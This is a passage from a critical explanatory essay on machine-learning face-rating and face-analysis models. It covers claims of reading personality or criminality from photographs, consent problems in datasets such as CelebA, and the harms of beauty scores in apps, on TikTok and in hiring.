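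Other people have looks that divide opinion, and for them an average rating can be accurate but misleading. Liang and colleagues count a rating as an outlier if it is more than 2 points from the face's average, and they take the small share of outliers, under 0.4%, as a sign of reliable labelling. But if a face averaged 3 because half the volunteers gave it a 1 and half a 5, no rating would be an outlier. Splits this extreme must be rare in SCUT-FBP5500, since the standard deviation of the ratings for most faces is only 0.6 to 0.7. Even so, if a model gave the spread of likely ratings alongside the average, such a person could learn that some people find them very attractive, which they couldn't tell from a score of 3 alone.

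## Can a model read character from a face?

A beauty-score model only has to predict what people think of a face. Some researchers have tried the harder task of predicting what the person is like.

*Physiognomy* is the practice of inferring character from the body, chiefly the face. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) traces it to ancient Mesopotamia. Its best-known promoter, the 18th-century Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater, taught that good people are handsome and bad people ugly. In the 19th century the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso claimed that "born criminals" have recognisable features. According to *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020), scientists later rejected his work because he had no valid control groups. Physiognomy also helped justify slavery and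 forced sterilisation, and it lost public favour after the fall of Nazi Germany.

### Why people agree about strangers

*Social Attributions from Faces* (Todorov, Olivola and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can form an impression of a face in 34 milliseconds, and that looking for more than 200 milliseconds doesn't change it. In one experiment, extra time only made people more confident. Three- and four-year-olds agree about faces roughly as much as adults do. Individuals still differ, as Kramer and colleagues' students did about which celebrities looked trustworthy, but there is a clear consensus.

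Todorov and colleagues explain this consensus by the fact that most people use the same cues, which can be informative in the immediate situation. A smile suggests that someone is friendly now, and an angry face is a reason for caution. But people also apply these cues to faces at rest, so a man whose neutral face resembles an angry one looks aggressive, and an adult with a babyish face looks honest and naive. The resting shape of a man's eyebrows is little help in predicting whether he will repay a loan, and Todorov and colleagues call these impressions "poor indicators of stable personality traits". Sutherland and Young (2022) similarly conclude that the accuracy of such impressions is limited at best.

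A model can capture such impressions without anyone claiming that they are true. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) used more than a million judgments of computer-generated faces to model over 30 attributes, including age and trustworthiness. The model's accuracy approaches the level of agreement between human raters, and it can also predict how to alter a face so that the person looks more trustworthy. The researchers describe the traits as ones that people infer, and call the judgments "superficial" in their title. Andrews and colleagues list a "Peterson et al." among studies that claim to detect hidden character traits. If they mean this paper, the criticism is misplaced, because the researchers claim only to predict what observers will think.

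### Training on personality tests

Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, trained a model to predict personality from photographs, using people's own questionnaire answers instead of raters' impressions. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Russian-speaking volunteers answered 75 questions about themselves and uploaded photographs. The researchers asked them to face the camera in good light, with a neutral expression and no makeup. They then used a network trained on CelebA to remove celebrities' pictures. After this and other screening, 31,367 photographs from 12,447 people remained.

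One network turned each face into a list of 128 numbers, and another learned to predict the questionnaire scores from those numbers, separately for women and men. The table shows the correlations between the predicted and actual scores for 1,245 people left out of training. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for.

| Trait | Men: correlation | Men: variance explained | Women: correlation | Women: variance explained |
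|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.360 | 13.0% | 0.335 | 11.2% |
| Neuroticism | 0.210 | 4.4% | 0.284 | 8.1% |
| Extraversion | 0.187 | 3.5% | 0.266 | 7.1% |
| Agreeableness | 0.214 | 4.6% | 0.238 | 5.7% |
| Openness | 0.189 | 3.6% | 0.137 | 1.9% |

The average correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation in trait scores. Kachur and colleagues calculated that a model this accurate would correctly identify which of two people scores higher on a trait 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its typical error would be about 3% smaller than if it predicted the average score for everyone.

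These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may not come from the shape of the face. Kachur and colleagues acknowledge that makeup, head angle, slight expressions and the choice of photograph could have contributed, and that they can't separate these effects from those of facial features. This matters most for conscientiousness, the trait their model predicted best. Conscientious volunteers may have followed the photo instructions more carefully, so the model could have learned to recognise a well-taken picture.

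### The "Photo Big 5"

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) applied an updated version of this model to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who had graduated from leading American MBA programmes since 2000. They called the resulting scores the "Photo Big 5" and compared them with the graduates' careers. None of the graduates took a personality test for the study, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the researchers work.

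The researchers also relied on estimates of pay, which a data company, Revelio Labs, made from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The differences in pay therefore come from differences in the kinds of job people held.

For each outcome, Guenzel and colleagues combined the five scores in the way that best fit the data. They then compared the 20% of graduates with the most "desirable" combined scores to the 20% with the least desirable.

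| Difference between top and bottom fifths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First pay after the MBA, allowing only for graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| First pay, with all the main controls | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| First pay, also comparing people in the same occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Pay growth by the fifth year | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Time spent at the first employer | 20% | 37% |
| Rank of MBA school | 2.6 places | 6.6 places |

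The data determine which combination of the five scores counts as desirable, so even meaningless scores would show some gap. The published margins of error suggest that chance alone could produce a gap of about 2.4% in women's pay growth. The gaps in starting pay are too large for chance to explain.

The scores are still of little use for predicting one person's career. On their own, they account for 0.1% of the variation in school rank among men and 1.2% among women. For starting pay, the published figures imply less than 1% for either sex. If you took two random male graduates and chose the one with the better score, he would be the better paid about 52% of the time.

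Guenzel and colleagues compare the effect with other influences on pay. For men, the 4.3% gap between the top and bottom fifths of personality scores is larger than the 3.5% gap they find between Black and white graduates. They also say it is much larger than the effect of attractiveness, which is 1.4% for men. But the 1.4% is for a difference of one standard deviation, and the top and bottom fifths of a bell curve are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. Between those fifths, the attractiveness gap would be about 3.9% for men, almost as large as the personality gap. For women, it would be about 2%, less than half the personality gap.

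### Personality or a look that employers like?

A score for how outgoing a man's face looks could predict whether he gets a better job without measuring anything about his personality. This would happen if recruiters favoured men who look outgoing and looking outgoing had nothing to do with being outgoing. This is realistic, since Over and Cook report that first impressions are rarely accurate but can influence hiring decisions.

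Guenzel and colleagues controlled for race, age, school and attractiveness, and for features of the photograph, including facial expression, glasses, blurriness and signs of editing. When they also controlled for grades and test scores in a smaller group of graduates from top schools, the pay gap hardly changed, so academic ability does not seem to explain it.

These controls don't rule out a preference for certain looks. The attractiveness score, which came from software by Liang and colleagues, the creators of SCUT-FBP5500, reduces a person's appearance to one number. Two equally attractive men may differ greatly in how confident or competent they look, and the researchers didn't control for either impression. They say that other people's perceptions of personality are beyond the scope of their paper, so they leave this explanation open.

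Another problem is that many of the men had probably started their careers before their LinkedIn photographs were taken, so a successful career could have influenced how they presented themselves. Men were about 30 when they finished their MBA, but software estimated their age in the photographs as 34 on average. However, the researchers compared the LinkedIn photographs of 273 graduates with pictures from their schools' directories, taken eight years earlier on average, and the two sets of scores agreed fairly well.

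The size of the effect also gives some reason for doubt. With all the main controls, a man whose extraversion score is one standard deviation higher has about 1.7% higher pay. In Kachur and colleagues' test, this score had a correlation of only 0.187 with men's own reports of their extraversion. If the score predicts pay only because it measures extraversion, the effect of the trait itself must be much larger:

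1.7% / 0.187 = about 9% higher pay per standard deviation

This is equivalent to attending a school ranked about 18 places higher, based on the researchers' estimates. The calculation is rough because the updated model may be more accurate and the five scores overlap. But some of the effect may well come from appearance itself.

The men's scores also correlate with one another in ways that real personality traits apparently don't. The table compares the scores with men's answers to Kachur and colleagues' questionnaire.

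| Pair of traits, men | Correlation in questionnaire answers | Correlation in LinkedIn photo scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.41 | −0.30 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | −0.12 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion and openness | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | −0.46 | −0.06 |

American MBA graduates may differ from Russian-speaking volunteers, but it would be surprising if conscientious men were slightly less open in one group and much more open in the other. A simpler explanation is that several of the men's scores depend on the same feature of the photographs.

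The best evidence that the scores do measure personality is that the results resemble those of studies that used real personality tests. Conscientiousness goes with better schools and extraversion with higher pay. In a 2026 version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues add that people tend to work in occupations that value their measured traits, and earn more when the two match. But an employer who wants an outgoing salesman may choose a man because he looks outgoing, which would produce much the same results.

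Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the graduates a personality test and asking strangers to rate their photographs. If the model's scores no longer predicted pay once researchers accounted for the strangers' ratings, a preference for certain looks would be the better explanation. If the scores stopped predicting pay once researchers accounted for the test results instead, they would probably be measuring personality.

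Guenzel and colleagues don't advocate using the scores in hiring, although companies already sell other AI personality assessments to employers. They object that screening people by features they can barely change violates those people's autonomy. It also weakens the incentive to improve, for example by becoming more organised, because the improvement might not show in a person's face.

### How a classifier can seem to recognise criminals

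Differences between photographs can produce much more impressive results than these. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend a network that distinguished "criminals" from "non-criminals" with 89.5% accuracy. They trained it on ID-style photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them labelled criminal. Always answering "non-criminal" would have been right 61% of the time, so the network had found a real difference between the two sets of pictures.

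Police forces had published or supplied all of the criminals' photographs, while Wu and Zhang collected the non-criminals' photographs from the web. Most of these were official portraits for the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents. A man posing for his firm's website has a reason to look pleasant, and some critics thought they saw hints of a smile in the average non-criminal faces. Wu and Zhang reply that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only more relaxed faces. But a more relaxed expression could also help the network tell the groups apart, and they admit that they hadn't controlled for such faint differences. A slight smile changes both the curve of the upper lip and the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, which are two of the three facial measurements they highlight.

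When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network hadn't simply memorised the photographs. When they added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, the network was still 77% accurate. But neither test controls for differences in expression or social class. About half of the non-criminals had university degrees, and Wu and Zhang expect accuracy would fall if they could control for socioeconomic status.

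Bowyer and colleagues showed that when pictures of criminals and non-criminals come from different sources, a classifier can learn to recognise the kind of photograph rather than criminality. They took 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 ordinary photographs from the web, and labelled the first group criminal and the second non-criminal. A simple classifier trained on 60% of these pictures was 95.9% accurate on the other 40%. When they tried it on 689 photographs from a third collection, it labelled 63% of them criminal, although they expected almost nobody in that collection to have a criminal record.

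They recommend that journals reject any such study in which the photographs for each label come from a different source. A better test would use identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record, or similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. They also mention a study that used one source for both groups. People judging the faces did slightly better than chance, but the study concluded that something other than the face was probably influencing their decisions.

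Even if Wu and Zhang's accuracy figures were valid, most of the men their network flagged would be innocent. They make this point themselves, using a crime rate of 0.36%. Among 100,000 men, 360 would be criminals, and the network would flag about 320 of them. It would also flag 7% of the other 99,640, or about 6,975 men. Only 4.4% of those flagged would be criminals. Wu and Zhang oppose any practical use of the method.

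The label "criminal" is also a problem, because people's faces don't change when they break the law. Bowyer and colleagues imagine photographs of one man before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Labelling all of them "criminal" assumes he was born one, while labelling only some of them assumes that a plan, an act or a verdict changed his face.

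### Real patterns, doubtful explanations

Andrews and colleagues accept that these models find real patterns. They object that researchers treat accuracy as evidence for one explanation without ruling out the others. For example, Kachur and colleagues suggest that their results may have a biological basis, but also that picture quality could explain some of them. Their model would be equally accurate either way.

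Even careful controls may not remove differences in pose. Andrews and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski and others, whose model predicted students' political views from photographs with a correlation of 0.22. The study controlled for grooming, expression and posture, and reported that liberals had smaller lower faces. But tilting the head forward also makes the lower face look smaller, so the model may have detected a small difference in how liberal and conservative students held their heads.

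Andrews and colleagues go further and argue that only biological evidence about the mechanism could justify these claims. That is reasonable when researchers say that genes or hormones link faces to character, but too strict when they say only that photographs help predict a trait, because they could test that claim on new people photographed under the same conditions.

Defenders of this research reply that a weak correlation can still be real and useful. Kachur and colleagues point out that strangers' ratings of someone's personality usually correlate between −0.01 and 0.29 with that person's own answers, so their model does better than a typical stranger. They also suggest why faces and personality might be connected. Genes and hormones may affect both, people may develop the character others expect of them, and habitual expressions may leave lines on the face. Guenzel and colleagues add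 that employers routinely consider school rank, although it also explains little of the variation in careers.

Such a correlation could be useful for studying averages across thousands of people, if researchers knew what caused it. It is much less useful for judging individuals, since a model that is right about 58% of pairs is wrong about 42%. The cause also affects whether the scores would stay accurate once employers used them. If the model responds to how people pose or which picture they choose, applicants could learn to submit a better photograph. If it responds to the structure of the face, most applicants could do nothing about a bad score, even if the score was wrong.

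## Did the people in the photographs consent?

CelebA's makers collected photographs of 10,177 celebrities from the web, and a labelling company marked each photograph as attractive or not. Nothing in their descriptions of the dataset suggests that they asked the celebrities for permission to use the photographs in research or to have them labelled this way.

### Where the pictures came from

CelebA's photographs were originally meant for training face-recognition software. The group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong listed celebrities' names, searched the web for pictures of each one, and later enlarged the collection into CelebFaces+. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, describe it as 202,599 images of 10,177 people "collected from the Internet". CelebA has the same number of images and people. According to *Dataset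 Cleaning* (2020), it is CelebFaces+ with 40 attributes and the positions of five facial points added. The celebrities were already in a research dataset before anyone judged their looks for CelebA.

MMLAB, the group's laboratory, allows people to use CelebA only for non-commercial research, according to the dataset's official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. Users may not sell the images or any "derived data", or pass on copies outside their own site. MMLAB can end anyone's access at any time. It also states that it doesn't own the images and isn't responsible for their content or meaning. A copy of the dataset's notes on DagsHub, a data-hosting site, adds that the makers don't own the copyrights.

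These terms are an agreement between the laboratory and the dataset's users. They give the people pictured no procedure for having a photograph removed, and they don't require users to delete a photograph when the person in it objects. An actor who learned that she was in CelebA could write to the two researchers listed as contacts, but even if they deleted her pictures, other copies would remain. TensorFlow offers CelebA as a ready-made dataset, and Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, hosts a copy alongside MMLAB's terms, which forbid users to distribute the dataset.

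### Four permissions

An actor on a red carpet could give or refuse four separate permissions:

- to be photographed;
- to have the photograph published;
- to have it used in research;
- to be judged attractive or not, in a public file that nobody can recall.

*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* recounts an older case, in which a picture of Lena Söderberg, cropped from the November 1972 centrefold of *Playboy*, became one of the most widely used test images in early computer vision. Agreeing to pose for a magazine is easily mistaken for agreeing to become an engineering benchmark, but it covers only appearing in the magazine.

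Fame weakens objections to having one's photograph taken and published. Celebrities go to premieres knowing that photographers will be there, publicity is part of their work, and the public has some legitimate interest in seeing prominent people. This argument is weaker for a picture taken outside someone's home, and none of the files MMLAB lists records the occasion of each photograph. Fame may also support some research uses, such as a film historian studying published portraits without asking every actor for permission.

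One could argue that celebrities have also accepted being judged. Magazines rank their looks, and actors can expect strangers to have opinions about them. An anonymous rating in a research dataset seems to add little to the judgment they already face.

A critic who calls an actor plain does so under their own name, and readers can disagree. CelebA's attractiveness labels have no named author or stated reasons, and developers receive them as the correct answers. Dataset Ninja counts 98,766 photographs labeled not attractive. A model trained on these labels can also rate photographs of people who aren't famous, and celebrities can't consent to that on their behalf. The harm to well-known actors is probably slight, since few will ever hear of the label, but having a public career doesn't mean they agreed to be used as examples of unattractive faces.

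People outside public life have stronger grounds for objecting. The MBA graduates whose LinkedIn photographs researchers scored for personality had posted the pictures themselves, but for colleagues and employers to see. Asking people's permission to judge their looks is feasible. Photofeeler's users, for example, upload their own dating photos because they want strangers to rate them.

### What the London Set's subjects signed

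Grandas and colleagues tested commercial AI models on 102 photographs from the Face Research Lab London Set, released in 2017. Everyone pictured signed a consent form, which the researchers quote. The form lets researchers use the pictures, altered or not, in "lab-based and web-based studies" and show them in journals, news media and presentations to illustrate their work.

This wording covers photography, publication and research. It doesn't mention attractiveness, although people who pose for a face research laboratory might well expect participants to rate them.

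It is less clear whether the consent covers training a commercial rater. The set's creators released it under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the material, even for profit, if they credit the source. But a copyright licence passes on only the rights of whoever owns the photograph, and it can't extend what the person in the photograph agreed to. Commercial use also differs from research because a product goes on scoring faces for money, while a study ends once it has a finding. The consent is most naturally read as covering a researcher who trains a model to answer a scientific question, but not a company that trains one to sell scores.

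Testing a model is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a study, even when a company runs the test, as one did here. Grandas and colleagues say they did not need ethics board approval because they collected no new data from human participants. Reusing existing data on that basis is common, but it left the researchers to decide whether people who signed up for "studies" would have expected this one.

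### A dataset built on consent

In 2025 Sony AI released FHIBE, a benchmark for checking whether vision software works equally well for different people. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, describe how the company obtained its 10,318 images of 1,981 adults. Each person signed a form and received at least the local minimum wage for the time spent. Sony required recruiters to warn people that others might misuse the pictures, for example in deepfakes. Candidates had to pass a short English test because the project's documents were in English.

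People can withdraw their consent later and keep the money. Sony then releases a new version without their images and emails all registered users asking them to delete the old one. Withdrawal can't change software that someone has already developed with the data.

| Permission | CelebA | London Set | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be photographed | Not recorded, but likely for most pictures | Yes | Yes |
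| To have the photograph published | Not recorded | Yes, to illustrate research | Yes |
| To have it used in research | No record of anyone asking | Yes, in studies | Yes, mainly for evaluating software |
| To be judged attractive or not | No record of anyone asking | Not mentioned in the quoted wording | Not requested |

FHIBE records no attractiveness ratings or other impressions of character. The people pictured report their own traits, including age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, hair and facial marks, whereas CelebA's workers decided from a photograph whether someone was male. FHIBE's annotators add mostly geometric information, such as the angle of the head and the outline of the body.

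A developer could not use FHIBE to build a beauty-score model without breaking its terms. They forbid training any model on the images, except to detect or reduce bias, and predicting people's "sensitive or subjective, non-observable features". The examples given don't include attractiveness, but it would be hard to argue that it isn't subjective.

Consent on this scale is expensive. FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000, not counting the work of 25 staff. At roughly $30 an image, a collection the size of CelebA would cost about $6 million before those fixed costs. Alice Xiang, one of FHIBE's creators, says in Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* that what the team wanted turned out to be "far above the industry standard".

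Even with this process, Sony couldn't rule out that a few participants had submitted pictures taken from the web, so it searched for matches online. It also excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. The datasheet gives no reason, though some of these states have laws on biometric data.

### Labels that outlive their dataset

People in a dataset can be given attractiveness labels that no human chose, because researchers use models trained on labelled photographs to label new ones. Yu, in *Your face is average. According to that guy*, describes a research team that used a model trained on CelebA to label the attributes of faces in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,414 celebrity photographs from the film site IMDb. The team then used those labels as the "ground truth" for training another model. Yu doesn't say whether Attractive was among the attributes. It was in MAAD-Face,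 whose makers also labelled new photographs with a classifier trained on CelebA.

CelebA's list of attributes has also moved into work where beauty is irrelevant. MMLAB's *CelebA-Spoof* is a dataset for training software to detect when someone shows a camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, instead of a live face. It includes all 40 of CelebA's attribute types, including attractiveness. MMLAB says this lets researchers study the problem from various perspectives, but it is hard to see why detecting a printed photograph would require judging the person's looks.

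Withdrawing a dataset does not reliably stop people from using it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers citing three datasets of faces or people. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two of the three, had taken them down in April 2019 after criticism. In a 20% sample of papers, researchers still used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times in 2020, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample was typical, the full totals were about 270 and 365.

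One reason was that other people had made their own versions. Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives of the three datasets, seven of which added new labels. Two of those seven added attributes such as "attractiveness", so people whose pictures were in a dataset made for recognition or tracking were later judged on their looks.

Another reason was that the creators hadn't clearly told anyone to stop. Microsoft, which made MS-Celeb-1M, told a journalist only that "the research challenge is over". *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using the dataset, compared with 21 in Peng and colleagues' earlier search. Use may have declined, but the two searches used different methods. The 2023 study also states that the withdrawn datasets are no longer publicly available, whereas Peng and colleagues had found MS-Celeb-1M on Academic Torrents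 and Archive.org.

Licences also did little to limit use. MS-Celeb-1M was for non-commercial research only. Those 21 projects all shared models trained on it, and 18 of them released the models under licences that allow commercial use. The other three kept the restriction. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) points out that dataset makers can't enforce such terms once other people have the data. Peng and colleagues also quote developers who assume that a licence on data doesn't bind models trained on it, but call this evidence anecdotal. CelebA's terms restrict "derived data" but don't specify whether that includes trained models.

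### What a user can find out

FaceAnalysis' *Free AI Face Analysis Test & Face Score* is a public web page that rates uploaded photographs from 1 to 10. According to the page, the model learned from "thousands of face photos rated by 60 real people", and the photographs were natural and bare-faced.

FaceAnalysis doesn't name its dataset, so users can't find out whether the people in the training photographs agreed to this use. A 55-year-old woman in Lagos who uploads a picture and gets a 5 also can't learn from the page whether those photographs included anyone who looked like her, or whether any of the 60 raters was her age or had ever lived in Africa. SCUT-FBP5500 also had 60 raters, but that isn't enough to show that FaceAnalysis used it.

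The page sensibly warns that the score is an estimate for one photograph rather than an objective judgment, and advises against comparing people across demographic groups. But it also promises a "more objective" result to anyone who uploads several pictures. Although extra pictures can average out bad lighting or an odd expression, the score will still reflect the taste of the same 60 people.

Asking a company directly may not help much. When Yu asked Betaface, a commercial face-analysis service, how it decided that a feature was "average", its chief technology officer replied that the company had "our own general average model". Yu also asked 200 people how far apart the eyes were in each of eight faces. Eye distance can be measured objectively, but the most common answer matched Betaface's for only four of the faces.

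### The raters

Raters also have interests, but there is almost no record of how CelebA's raters were treated. The emails from 2017 show that the 50 workers were paid, but not how much they earned or what instructions they followed. If only one person labelled each photograph, each worker made about 162,000 decisions in three months, including about 4,000 on whether a face was attractive.

A little more is known about PubFig, an older celebrity dataset whose attributes include "attractive woman". According to Yu, its creators hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them a few examples the creators had labelled themselves. Three workers did each job, and the creators kept only unanimous answers. The workers may have learned the creators' taste from the examples, and keeping only unanimous answers removed any evidence of disagreement.

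FHIBE is an example of fuller documentation. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that annotators received at least the minimum wage and worked from illustrated training materials. It also lists risks to the annotators, such as seeing offensive pictures or having strangers obtain their demographic details.

Rating beauty also carries a risk for the raters, because their answers reveal their preferences. For example, anyone who linked one of MEBeauty's rater codes to a name could see which faces that person found unattractive, and whether those faces were mostly from one ethnic group. Raters should know before they start whether their individual answers will be published.

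## Where are face-rating models used, and whom do they harm?

Face-rating models run in phone apps, online contests and cloud services that companies rent, and one developer says TikTok contains one too. The harm they do depends mostly on who sees the score and who acts on it. For example, a teenager who gets a 4 may take it as a fact about his face, and a job applicant may never learn that a score exists if only the employer receives it.

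### Scores shown to the person pictured

Beauty.AI was a 2016 online beauty contest in which algorithms run by a group called Youth Laboratories judged selfies on features such as symmetry and wrinkles. Sam Levin reported in the *Guardian* that roughly 6,000 people from more than 100 countries entered. Of the 44 winners, nearly all were white, a handful were Asian and only one had dark skin. Alex Zhavoronkov, the contest's chief science officer, mainly blamed training data that included too few people from minorities.

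Most of the entrants were also white, so the list of winners alone doesn't show how biased the algorithms were. If one in ten entrants had dark skin, judging that ignored skin colour would produce about four dark-skinned winners on average, but one or none about 6% of the time. If one in five did, it would produce one or none less than 0.1% of the time. Levin mentions large groups of entrants from India and Africa, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The entrants had volunteered to be judged and lost little by not winning. The harm was closer to what Katzman and colleagues call demeaning a group, since the organisers had promised an impartial jury and its choices presented beauty as almost entirely white.

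Many face-rating apps are part of *looksmaxxing*, the effort to make oneself as attractive as possible. It ranges from skincare and exercise to severe diets, cosmetic procedures and "bone smashing", in which people hit their own faces with hard objects to try to reshape them. For *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days*, published in MedPage Today, the nurse Austria (2026) tried three of the most popular apps: Umax, LooksMax AI and PSL. Austria couldn't see a score without paying for a subscription. One app promised to make subscribers "top-tier attractive" in 90 days. Before assessing anything, all three displayed much the same ideal of symmetrical faces, light eyes, fair skin and prominent bones. None meaningfully checked Austria's age. By one estimate, people downloaded Umax 200,000 times in one month.

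Companies that sell improvement plans through face-rating apps have a commercial reason to find faults in users' faces, although nobody has shown that they lower scores to sell subscriptions.

Live comparison sites, such as Omoggle, make users' scores public. The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) describes services that compare users' scores in real time and declare a winner, while viewers rate or mock the low scorers in a live chat. Some of these platforms say they are for adults but may not check ages reliably. Because the humiliation comes from the audience, an inaccurate score would hurt just as much as an accurate one.

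### Do the scores harm teenagers?

Experts have given plausible reasons for concern. Dawn Branley-Bell, a psychologist at Northumbria University, argues that people can dismiss an insult as one person's opinion, but a "4" from a computer feels like the result of scientific analysis. Someone already anxious about their looks might respond by eating too little or exercising too much. Gene Beresin, a professor of psychiatry whom Austria cites, reports a sharp rise in the number of teenage boys so worried about their appearance that they develop eating disorders or body dysmorphia, a distressing fixation on perceived flaws.

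Beresin's report is based on clinical experience, which is stronger evidence than a prediction but doesn't separate the apps' effects from other causes. Boys who already dislike their faces may be most likely to download a face-rating app, so the app's users could be more troubled than other boys even if the score had no effect. The Korea Times notes that no direct research has yet shown that AI beauty ratings cause such behaviour, and that eating disorders have many causes.

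The nearest evidence concerns social media more broadly. In *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress*, Thai, Davis and colleagues (2023) studied 220 heavy users aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. They randomly assigned some participants to limit social media on their phones to an hour a day. After three weeks, this group felt better about their appearance and weight than before, while the others did not. Because the assignment was random, the limit probably caused the improvement. But a face-rating app scores users' own pictures, which could have a larger or smaller effect than seeing thousands of other people's pictures on social media.

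*The Looks Trap*, a recent investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, examined what TikTok recommends to boys who worry about their looks. Researchers created six accounts registered as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland, paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, then scrolled for two hours (Faisal, 2026, *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts*). Harmful looksmaxxing videos appeared within eight minutes and self-harm videos within five. According to Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026), one in four of the recommended videos broke TikTok's safety rules.

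The 6,781 posts the researchers analysed came from only six accounts, which all behaved as anxious boys might, so the figures don't describe an ordinary teenager's feed. The investigation also didn't measure harm to real boys or test any face-rating model. It does show that a boy looking for fitness videos can quickly reach a community that treats his face as something to fix. A score of 4 is likely to do the most damage in that setting.

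A direct test of whether scores change how people feel about their looks would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly give adult volunteers a high score, a low score or no score, measure those feelings before and after, and then explain that the scores were made up. Doing this with teenagers would be hard to justify, so evidence about them may have to come from following app users over time.

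### Scores the user doesn't see

TikTok once had human moderators limit some people's audience because of their looks. In March 2020 Sam Biddle, Paulo Victor Ribeiro and Tatiana Dias published leaked company rules in the *Intercept*. Moderators were to keep videos out of the "For You" feed, where most users find new material, if the people in them had an "abnormal body shape", "ugly facial looks" or too many wrinkles. The stated reason was that unattractive people or surroundings would put off new users. TikTok replied that the rules had been an early, blunt attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in force, but that explanation doesn't fit the commercial reason given in the rules.

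In November 2026 a software engineer, Ayo Omolewa, said that TikTok's app also contains a model that scores attractiveness. *Developer Claims TikTok Secretly Rates How Attractive You Are* (Charles, 2026) reported the claim the next day, and *La herramienta que te dice qué tan atractivo podrías ser* (24 Horas, 2026) gives more detail. Omolewa says he took the app apart and found more than 25 AI models, including some that estimate age, gender, mood and attractiveness. He adapted several to run in a web browser, where anyone can try them on a photograph. He also says his tests showed "significant negative bias against darker skin and older faces", but his post gives no figures.

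TikTok has not publicly confirmed that the models exist or explained how they work, according to 24 Horas. The terms of service that Omolewa shared, dated February 2021, mention automated analysis for personalised search results, advertising and spam detection, but don't confirm his more specific claims.

Independent research supports part of his account. *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* (West, Thiemt and colleagues, 2024) traced what TikTok's Android app did with pictures from the phone's camera. The researchers found that whenever the camera was on, even with no filter selected, the app looked for faces and estimated each person's age and a value called "boy prob", apparently the probability that the person was male. It saved the results in an encrypted file on the phone. The model ran in ByteNN, the same software from which Omolewa says he took his model.

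West and colleagues tested the model by putting a phone in a dark room and showing it tens of thousands of FairFace photographs on a screen. For children under three, the median estimated age was 13. The model's sex predictions were also less confident for Black people than for any other group. The researchers don't report an attractiveness score, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because they found the model by looking for probabilities in the app's log messages and could have missed a score that the app didn't log. TikTok may also have added one since.

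The evidence that TikTok analyses faces on users' phones is therefore good, and Omolewa's tool lets other engineers check whether the app's files include an attractiveness model. Finding one wouldn't show that TikTok applies it to every user, or that people with low scores reach fewer viewers. The app might use the score to adjust a beauty filter, for example. To find out whether the score affects recommendations, researchers could post otherwise identical videos with more and less attractive faces from many new accounts and compare how often TikTok recommends them.

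Hidden scores of this kind are easy to buy. Tencent Cloud's *DetectFaceAttributes* lets customers request beauty scores for up to five faces in a photograph. Customers submit the image or a link to it, so the people pictured need not know. Tencent Cloud's *Face attribute information* defines the score only as a whole number from 0 to 100. Alibaba Cloud also returns attractiveness, along with age, gender and mood, in a service it recommends for tasks such as confirming a user's identity.

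Checking someone's identity doesn't require rating their looks, and neither company's description gives a purpose for the beauty score. In Tencent's example, a customer asks only about the eyes, and the software returns a beauty score of 0 because the customer didn't request one. A careless programmer could store that 0 as a real rating, and the error could go unnoticed.

### Scores that could decide who gets a job

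The best-known case in hiring is HireVue, which sells software that assesses recorded job interviews. The software analyzed facial expressions rather than attractiveness. Drew Harwell reported in the *Washington Post* in 2019 that a candidate's facial movements could make up 29% of the score. In January 2021, after sustained criticism, HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. The company said its analysis of candidates' language had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value.

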